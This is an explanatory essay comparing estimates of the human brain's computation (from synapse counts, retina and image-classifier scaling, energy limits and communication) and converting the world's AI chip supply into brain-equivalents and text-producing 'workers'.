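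Despite the 200,000-fold error, the investigator's figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is sufficient, though far more than necessary, because a computer that could simulate every transistor in a V100 could do whatever the V100 does. An estimate that is too low is worse because it isn't sufficient. This happens when the investigator picks a level of description that leaves out part of the computation. Counting the signals between neurons, for instance, puts no firm limit on the work done inside them, because a small input and a small output can have an enormous computation between them. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, and its two prime factors together are no longer, but finding them took around 900 years of processor time. Neurons probably don't factor large numbers, but little information going in and out doesn't show that their computation is simple. Simulating a nervous system and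 checking that it behaves like the real one would guard against an estimate that is too low. Carlsmith doubted that a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle to building such a simulation for *C. elegans*.

### A 2025 estimate of more than 10¹⁸

The method's inputs can also be used to check new estimates. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the human brain at 86 petaFLOP/s (8.6 × 10¹⁶) to 6.24 exaFLOP/s (6.24 × 10¹⁸), a range that combines the results of two unrelated calculations. They simulated small groups of neurons, mostly five or ten at a time, and found that many groups settle into repeating patterns of spikes. They propose that the brain stores memories as such patterns, and extrapolate from there to 86 billion neurons.

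One calculation counts spikes. Ma and Guo allow 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, about one for each synapse on the neuron that fires, and assume 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 1,000 FLOP × 1,000 Hz = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 10,000 FLOP × 2,000 Hz = 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

They get the firing rate from the pause of 0.5 to 1 millisecond after each spike, during which a neuron can't fire again. This gives the highest rate physically possible for one cell, and they apply it to every cell in the brain at once. In their own simulations, even a fully connected group of neurons reached only about 340 Hz. They cite Lennie's 2003 paper for the brain's energy use, but that paper implies that an average of 13 Hz would take more energy than the whole body has. With 0.1 to 1 Hz instead, their formula gives 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, almost exactly what Carlsmith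 gets for synapses at one FLOP per spike.

The figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ comes from memory. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain can store 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, assume that it works through all of this every 50 milliseconds, and count one FLOP for every three 64-bit numbers:

(7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

To get so much storage, Ma and Guo assume that the brain can distinguish spikes whose timing differs by as little as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they take as the physical limit. Random noise in the ion channels can shift a spike by up to a few milliseconds, so no neuron could use such small differences. They also assume that groups of neurons are nested inside larger groups in four layers, each of which adds storage. Without the nesting, their conservative estimate is 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and the same formula then gives about 7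 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 900 times less. They support the higher figure by pointing out that it would bring the brain's energy use close to the physical minimum for that much computation, but every lower figure is also compatible with that limit.

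## Estimating one brain from function, energy and communication

Counting synapses and spikes gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but nobody has tested whether a program built to those specifications can do what a brain does. Another method is to find a task that both part of the brain and a machine can do, measure how much computation the machine uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Researchers have also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy supply and from the communication between its neurons.

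### Scaling up the retina

Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do some of the same work. Its light-sensitive cells feed circuits that detect edges and motion. About a million output cells, called ganglion cells, then send the results down the optic nerve, and each reports on its own patch of the image. A robot-vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. People stop distinguishing separate images at about ten per second, so Moravec used that as the rate:

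1,000,000 output cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The figure of 10⁹ is probably too low for everything the retina does, partly because people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Carlsmith also lists several retinal functions that Moravec left out: anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to come, adapting to changing light levels, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith did not check the figure of 100 instructions, but one of his experts, Barak Pearlmutter, expected it to be accurate.

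More recent models attempt the stricter task of predicting the spikes of ganglion cells when the eye sees natural scenes. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, and the retina's own reliability is only 0.8. The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Most of this computation is image processing that all the cells can share, so 2,500 cells would take only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ each. At that rate, a million cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s.

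In 2017, Eleanor Batty and colleagues used a different kind of network to model primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variance. Carlsmith estimates that their network takes 10⁵ FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. If each ganglion cell needs its own copy, the retina takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Some of the gap arises because reproducing the exact spikes of a living eye is a stricter task than finding edges. Arbitrary choices, such as how many cells to divide the network's computation among, also explain some of it. A typical salamander experiment recorded 5 to 15 cells. Dividing by ten cells instead of 2,500 would give 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times more.

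The networks may also be much larger than necessary. The salamander model uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, while an efficient image classifier can name the objects in ten larger colour images per second with half as much computation. But neither retina model adapts to changing light, and both were trained on a narrow range of images, so a complete model might have to be larger.

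The next step, from retina to brain, multiplies these figures by anything from a thousand to a million, depending on what one scales by:

| Scaling by | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander model's 10¹³ | From the primate model's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
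| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The ratios differ because the retina's neurons are much smaller and more closely packed than those in ordinary brain tissue, and have fewer synapses each. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar's measurements imply 0.4 grams. Moravec defended scaling by mass and volume by arguing that evolution can make neurons smaller without changing the total energy and materials they use, and that their number therefore means little. Anders Sandberg replied that tissues differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair measure, and preferred to count neurons. If most of the computing happens at synapses, as the counting method assumes, scaling by synapses would be more consistent, and Moravec's retina estimate would then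 give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

All four ratios assume that the retina and the brain do equal amounts of computing per gram, neuron, synapse or watt. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals mostly travel one way, while the cortex has many loops. This suggests that the brain needs more computing than the ratios imply. Moravec argued that it needs less, because vision matters so much for survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average nerve tissue. Carlsmith found several retina specialists fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. He treats the results from the network models, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, as weak evidence that the brain needs more than the counting range.

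### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex is more like the rest of the cortex than the retina is, but nobody knows exactly what it does. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that labels photographs. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the network's top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, and one person who tried the task did about as well. The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, so it would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, which is roughly as fast as people can recognise them.

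Getting from there to a whole brain takes two more numbers: how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision, and what share of the brain does this job. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith makes the network 100 times larger and assumes that the job takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the job takes 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

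10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

His low estimate uses a network 10 times larger and 10% of the visual cortex, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. His high estimate uses a network 1,000 times larger and 1% of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, which gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. The factor of 100 has slightly more support, because a network of about that size handles photographs unlike those in its training data better. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a test built to remove some of the regularities they had relied on. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of things, and can recognise individual objects, such as a particular mug.

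The share of the brain is even harder to estimate. Image classifiers seem to resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Some units in their early layers respond to lines and edges, as neurons in V1 do, and their internal activity predicts about half of the explainable variance in recordings from monkey V1. But explainable variance includes only the variation in firing that depends on the picture, and this was more than 15% of the total variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

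Nick Beckstead, a colleague of Carlsmith's, compared this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that any fraction makes sense, even one as cautious as "at least a millionth". The choice of task also matters. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture as well as naming them, uses 300 times as many FLOP per picture as EfficientNet-B2.

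The comparison makes very high estimates somewhat harder to believe. For the brain to need well over 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a network that could do the work of 1% of V1 would have to use about a thousand times as many FLOP/s as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith concludes, without much confidence, that the counting range is not far too low.

The engineer Eric Drexler applied the same method to language in 2019, and argued that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably exceed the brain's basic capacity. He compared the share of such a machine that an AI system uses with the share of the brain's activity that goes on the same task:

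- Deep Speech 2, a program that could transcribe speech about as accurately as people, used 10⁹ FLOP/s, a millionth of the machine. Drexler assumed that recognising speech takes more than 0.1% of the brain, at least 1,000 times as large a share.
- Google's translation system used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second, or a ten-thousandth of the machine. Drexler's figure for the brain was 1%, a share 100 times as large.

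These numbers put the whole brain at about 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s, so a budget of 10¹⁵ leaves a margin of a factor of 100 to 1,000. The margin is necessary because the software and the brain don't do exactly the same jobs. A person listening to speech, unlike a transcription program, also works out what the speaker means and wants. If translation software did only a hundredth of the work done by the corresponding 1% of the brain, the margin would be gone. Estimates based on the computation needed to run current AI models cover a wider range of tasks but have the same problem.

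### The energy ceiling

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. To erase a bit, a computer takes a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 and puts it into a known state, such as 0. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this means giving off at least kT ln 2 of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961. For a brain at 310 kelvin running on 20 watts:

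1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin × 310 kelvin × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The real ceiling is somewhat lower, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on maintenance and other tasks besides signalling.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second for the same 20 watts, but the correct figure is 7 × 10²¹. He uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the Landauer limit at body temperature. The formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which is probably how the discrepancy arose. A factor of two hardly matters here.

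The ceiling applies directly to computers that do ordinary arithmetic. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most about 10²¹ such operations per second. Multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results. An efficient digital design erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second.

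The brain may not work like this, and a system can compute without erasing information. A multiplier that keeps one of its inputs along with the result loses no information, because dividing recovers the other input. In principle, a computer can do any computation in reversible steps like this, with modest extra time and memory. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is mostly steel, we can't work out from the mortar how many bricks a replacement would need.

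The ceiling becomes a limit on the FLOP/s a machine would need only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to imitate that step. Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception has to discard information, since the eye takes in trillions of photons and a person may only need to know whether to dodge left or right. Paul Christiano wasn't convinced that erasing is the natural way to compute. He said that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

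The stronger evidence is how much energy the brain's known mechanisms use. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion kT, mostly to pass on a single bit. Each molecule of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules for anything as useful as a FLOP, which would put the limit at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that a machine would need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain, more because neurons are so wasteful than because of Landauer's principle.

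The ceiling is also a poor guide to how much computing the brain does. Sandberg cites a simple model in which a network loses roughly one bit per neuron per spike. With 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second, the brain would erase 10¹¹ bits per second, about 70 billion times fewer than the ceiling allows. Only extremely detailed models come near the ceiling. For example, running the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations at each of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

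Energy use can also give an estimate of the number of events in the brain, without relying on physical limits. As Sandberg reports, Ralph Merkle calculated in 1989 that 10 watts could power 2 × 10¹⁵ short hops of a signal along nerve fibres each second. He took this to be about the number of synaptic operations, and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain. Karlheinz Meier estimated that a spike uses 10⁻¹⁰ joules and that passing a signal across a synapse uses 10⁻¹⁴ joules. With 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second and 10¹⁵ synapses, spikes and synaptic transmission each use 10 watts, which adds up to the brain's 20. This is a rough check on the number of events, but it doesn't show how much computation each one does.

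### The 10-terawatt computer

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing power of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power used by all of humanity. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10¹² times more efficient to match that. That would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

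Krauss didn't say what figure for the brain he had in mind, so Sandberg worked backwards. The world's computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average:

10¹³ watts ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules per operation) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

This estimate is higher than most published ones. The only comparable one that Sandberg found, by Paul Thagard, counts computing elements possibly as small as single protein molecules. Sandberg had used even higher numbers, 10²² to 10²⁵, in a 2009 blog post, but only to be on the safe side. He also found the estimate hard to reconcile with the fact that a graphics chip could already transcribe speech fairly well. It seemed absurd to him that this was only a hundred-billionth of what a brain does.

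The energy per operation was also out of date. Sandberg mentions a graphics chip that used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP, about 600 times less than the average. At that rate, a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 40 kilowatts, and one with 10¹⁷ would draw 4 megawatts. He puts the doubling time for efficiency at 1.57 years rather than three, which would cut Krauss's 120 years to about 63 even if the 10 terawatts were right.

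Sandberg objected more broadly that a machine need not do a task the way a brain does. A person might take an hour to sort a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds, because the person uses a huge amount of neural machinery for each simple comparison.

Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency depend on how much it computes, which is uncertain. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) assumes 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. It puts the Landauer limit for a 10-bit operation at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, though its inputs give a value closer to 10⁻¹⁹, and concludes that physics does not rule out an everyday device that computes as much as a brain. A V100 chip uses about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. A brain running on 20 watts would be about 15,000 times as efficient as the chip if it performed the equivalent of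 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but the two would be almost equally efficient if it performed 10¹³.

### Signals between neurons

Large computers often spend more time moving data than calculating, and this may be true of brains too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication. It compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from the Graph 500 supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark generates a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges, then follows the links outwards from one point until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links it follows per second.

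A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is itself a network, with neurons as points and synapses as links. AI Impacts counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed:

1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

At the end of 2014, the Sequoia supercomputer held the record, at about 0.23 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). By this measure, the brain was between one and about thirty times as fast as Sequoia. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, calculated that renting performance equal to the brain's would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If the price fell tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

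Points in the benchmark's network have 32 links on average, while neurons have thousands. The benchmark's links are random, which makes them hard for a computer to follow. A brain with mostly local connections would be easier to simulate. The estimate also leaves out communication inside neurons, and a spike may carry more information than a step along a link because its exact timing can matter. AI Impacts suggests treating the result as a minimum for simulating the brain's connections and spikes.

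To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two in eight leading supercomputers and found about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would have about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But this ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in machines built for other work, and it has changed as chips have changed. There is no particular reason to expect the same balance in brains, which evolved.

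Comparing the brain with a V100 chip gives very different estimates depending on whether one compares communication or memory. Allowing about 10 bits per spike, Christiano estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second over short distances and 10⁹ over long ones. The chip can move 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the chip communicates 10 to 300 times as fast as the brain, perhaps it also computes at least as fast, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory suggests a higher figure. Carlsmith notes that, at one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. Together they would have 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

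### Choosing a working value

Most of these methods give ranges that overlap somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, but they share some of their inputs:

| Method | FLOP/s for one brain | Inputs shared with counting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | – |
| Moravec's retina, all ways of scaling | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | number of neurons or synapses, if used for scaling |
| Network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | number of neurons or synapses, if used for scaling |
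| Image classifiers | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | number of neurons |
| Speech and translation software | 10¹² to 10¹³ | none |
| TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | number of synapses and firing rate |
| Energy ceiling | at most 7 × 10²¹ | none |

The TEPS estimate is hardly a separate method, since it multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses by 500 or 600 FLOP each, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. If the firing rate is wrong, both results are wrong by the same factor. The image-classifier estimates use different evidence, but their two most important inputs are guesses, so their agreement with the counting range may partly reflect what the guesser found reasonable. Moravec's estimate, which scales up from the retina by volume, is more independent because it uses neither synapses nor firing rates. It gives 10¹⁴, but covers only part of what the retina does.

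Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a program that can do the brain's tasks, however the program works. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. He also gives more detailed probabilities for the FLOP/s needed to run one narrower kind of program, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as the original.

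| FLOP/s for a model of this kind | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| below 10¹³ | about 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| above 10²¹ | about 5% |

The median is around 10¹⁵. A program that didn't have to resemble the brain might need much less. Carlsmith warns that his probabilities shifted even late in the project. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

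Later authors have drawn quite different numbers from this literature. Shiller defers to Carlsmith and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sharma uses 10¹⁶, the logarithmic midpoint of a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ cited from other sources. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is "known to be highly efficient". The result is 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. This adjustment turns an estimate of the brain into a forecast about software, though it may well be sensible to assume that real software will need more computing power than a brain does.

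*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives a much higher estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹, which is at the top of the 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ range it attributes to Carlsmith. According to Sandberg, AI Impacts had earlier found a median of 10¹⁸ among published estimates. That median mixes estimates for imitating the brain's abilities with estimates for simulating its cells, so it isn't an estimate of either.

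The choice of estimate greatly changes how many brains a computer equals. A computer with 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals 100,000 brains on Shiller's estimate, 10,000 on Sharma's and about 3,000 on the one in *GATE*. On the estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, it equals at most one brain, and possibly only a tenth of one.

A sensible approach is to work out every comparison three times, with 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, and to keep all three results through each later step. The middle value is Carlsmith's best guess, and the outer two are the ends of the counting range. By his probabilities for the brain-like model, there is about a 15% chance that the true figure is below 10¹³ and a 25% chance that it is above 10¹⁷, so a claim that a machine has enough computing power for a given number of brains should also be tested at 10²¹. A conclusion that holds at 10¹³ but fails at 10¹⁷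 depends on an unsettled question in neuroscience, however precisely the hardware has been measured.

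## Turning a hardware budget into a number of brains or workers

The comparison depends on hardware speed as well as brain compute. Manufacturers publish the speeds of their AI chips, but a chip's headline speed can be six to twelve times what it delivers on real work.

### From a data sheet to a working speed

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its advertised speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second assumes that two of every four weights are zero ("sparse"), so the chip can skip them. Few models have such weights, and with ordinary ("dense") weights the speed is half that, about 2 × 10¹⁵.

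Even that speed applies only to numbers stored in 8 bits, which can take just 256 different values. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A blog post on the growth of computing, *the singularity* (2025), gives the chip's speed as 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, which it reaches only with sparse data. The post also compares AI clusters with El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2025 Top500 list, at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That list ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so El Capitan's figure doesn't make it equivalent to 1,700 H100s.

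Newer chips are faster partly because they use even shorter numbers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips using 4-bit numbers. That is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip, compared with only about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ using 16-bit numbers.

The hardware's speed should be taken at the precision assumed in the estimate for the brain. If 8-bit numbers are enough to imitate a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, using the hardware's 16-bit speed undercounts the number of brains by a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

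No chip keeps up its dense speed all the time either. Epoch AI fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese language model, on Nvidia hardware. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, the chips reached about 65% of their stated maximum. Those tests don't establish the figure for every kind of work, but it serves as a rough allowance:

| FLOP/s for one chip | H100 | GB200 |
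|---|---|---|
| Headline speed, sparse data | 4 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 2 × 10¹⁶ (4-bit) |
| Dense data | 2 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 10¹⁶ (4-bit) |
| Dense data, 16-bit numbers | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same, at 65% of maximum | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

At equal precision, the GB200 is two and a half times as fast as the H100, although its headline speed is five times as high. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, a working H100 has the computing power of about two-thirds of a brain, and a GB200 that of about one and a half.

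Waiting for memory can keep the chips far below even this rate. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's main example, has a trillion weights and takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so fetching all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. In that time, its processors could do the arithmetic for several thousand tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read and write. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that each fetch produces one token for each of them. If a typical user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous users.

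### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, provides the most useful estimate of the world's supply of AI chips. It covers specialised chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not ordinary processors or phones. Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports to work out how many chips each company has sold. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's.

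Chip counts would mislead without conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e). The table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts sales of Google's TPU v5e chip at about 416,000 in early 2024, equivalent to only 83,000 H100e. The database counts chips once they are delivered, whether or not they are running, and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

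Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The total had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth held through 2026, sales that year would be about 33 million H100e, bringing the total to just over 50 million. The examples below use 30 million, a round number that the total would have passed around the middle of 2026 under this extrapolation.

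At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 30 million H100e have a peak speed of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table also shows how many brain-equivalents remain if 80% of the chips are running and those chips reach 65% of their peak speed. The 80% is the share running at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay before chips start running. The last row halves that number of brain-equivalents because Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute.

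| Part of the supply | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹³ | Brains at 10¹⁵ | Brains at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million H100e at peak | 3 × 10²² | 3 billion | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Running chips, at 65% of peak | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.6 billion | 16 million | 160,000 |
| At most, the five leading developers | 8 × 10²¹ | 800 million | 8 million | 80,000 |

The deductions together reduce the count by a factor of four, whereas the choice of estimate for brain compute changes it by a factor of 10,000. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely but possible, all 30 million H100e would equal 30 brains.

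Not all the chips outside the leading developers are available for brain-like work. Some run other companies' language models, but many run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute for these systems in mid-2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also sells access to Google's own models.

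Counting by memory gives far fewer brains than counting by computing power. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of GB200 chips, with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory per rack, and 21,000 racks' worth of the newer GB300, with 20.7 terabytes per rack. At one byte per synapse, a brain's weights take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, so the racks' combined 800,000 terabytes could hold about 800 to 8,000 different brains. The same racks had about 8 million H100e of computing power, roughly 40% of the world's AI total, which is enough for 8 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

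Both counts could be right if the simulated brains were copies that shared one set of weights, just as many users share one language model. Eight million brains that had each learned different things would need far more memory, or a way to store only their differences. Slower types of memory could hold more weights, but the processors would take longer to read them.

The chips also use much more power per brain-equivalent than a brain does. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at just over 15 million H100e. Those chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is about 670 watts per brain-equivalent, compared with 20 watts for a brain. A data centre typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it.

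### Hotz's "person of compute"

The programmer George Hotz made a popular early version of this conversion in 2023. In *A Person of Compute*, he defined one person as 20 petaFLOP/s (2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), the dense 16-bit speed of 64 Nvidia A100 chips. The chips filled one rack and drew about 30 kilowatts, and he put the price at around $250,000. He didn't explain where the 20 petaFLOP/s figure came from, but it lies between the middle and upper values for brain compute.

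Hotz used the person as a unit of computing speed and the person-year as a unit of total computation. The cluster that trained Meta's language model LLaMA had 2,048 A100s, or 32 people, and ran for about three weeks, so he counted the training as two person-years. He put GPT-4 at about 100 person-years. A machine costing $100 billion, which he gave as the cost of the International Space Station, would have the computing power of 400,000 people. He called this amount one "Tampa", after the city in Florida, and thought it was the most anyone could hope to build at the time. One "Humanity" was 20,000 Tampas.

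By this measure, 30 million H100e are equivalent to 1.5 million people, or almost four Tampas. Hotz assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every two years, and he expected a Humanity to cost as much as the space station in 24 years. But a 20,000-fold increase takes just over 14 doublings, which would take 29 years at that rate.

Hotz's unit is easy to remember, but like any brain-equivalent it measures hardware and not the ability to do a person's work.

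### Counting workers by tokens

Another method is to calculate how much computation an existing model needs to produce text at a chosen speed, and to count each stream of text at that speed as a worker. This method doesn't need an estimate for the brain.

For each token, a language model multiplies and adds once for every weight it uses. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token. A model that uses 100 billion therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, plus some extra for keeping track of the preceding text. Ten tokens per second is a generous pace for a worker, since people speak only two or three words per second:

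2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 10 tokens per second = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per worker

3 × 10²² FLOP/s ÷ 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per worker = 15 billion workers

A worker on this count needs 500 times less computing power than a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and five times less than a brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s. The brain figure covers everything a brain does, including seeing, controlling a body and learning from each day's experience, while the worker figure is the computing power needed to run one particular program that produces text, regardless of the text's quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models are 500 times as efficient as brains.

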